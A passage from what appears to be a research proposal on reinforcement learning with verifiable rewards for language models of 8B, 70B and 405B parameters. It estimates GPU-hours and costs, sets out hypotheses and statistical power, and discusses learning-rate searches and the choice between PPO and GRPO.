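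| 405B | 11,776 | 8 | 94,208 | $188,000 |
| All | | 24 | 121,408 | $243,000 |

That is close to the estimated $226,000 for the extra training behind Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The hours at 8B and 70B are approximate, since Ai2's sources give different lengths for those runs, but the 405B runs make up 78% of the total.

If size is the cause, the 405B model should gain more than the 70B model from both the DPO and SFT checkpoints and with both training sets. If recovery is the cause, the 405B model's advantage should appear when training starts from the DPO checkpoint and mostly vanish when it starts from the SFT checkpoint. If the data is the cause, the 70B model should gain nearly as much as the 405B model once it also trains on MATH alone.

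With two seeds per combination, the average size effect draws on eight runs at each size. If runs vary by 1 point, the standard error of that average is 0.5 points, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points. Within a single combination, it could reliably detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more. If runs vary by 4.2 points, as they did for Llama 3 70B in Tan and colleagues' work, even the average effect would have to be nearly 6 points to be detected as reliably.

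It therefore makes sense to start with the 16 smaller runs, which would cost about $54,000. They would show how much runs vary and whether the 70B model really gains so little. If it gained 7 points from MATH alone, the original contrast between 70B and 405B would disappear without the expense of a 405B run.

This design compares the models at the same settings, and it probably favors the largest one, because the learning rate of the 405B run is a third of the one Ai2 chose for 8B. Comparing the models at their best settings requires a search at each size. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 30% of a DPO run predicts the final ranking of settings fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.63 to 0.90. If this also holds for RLVR, trying three learning rates on each training set at all three sizes would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $55,000. The researchers would then repeat the main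 runs wherever the best rate differed from the common one. They could use part of the MATH training set for the search and keep the test set for the final comparison.

They would also have to choose an algorithm. PPO would stay closest to the original runs but requires choosing a size for the value model. GRPO needs no value model, but its cost per run could differ from the figures above.

The runs still wouldn't show how much results vary with SFT and DPO training, because all the runs at a given size would share the same SFT and DPO checkpoints. The drop in the 405B model's MATH score during DPO may have been due to chance in a single run. Training a new pair of starting checkpoints takes 4,416 GPU-hours at 70B, more than an RLVR run at that size. Ai2 hasn't published the corresponding hours for 405B.
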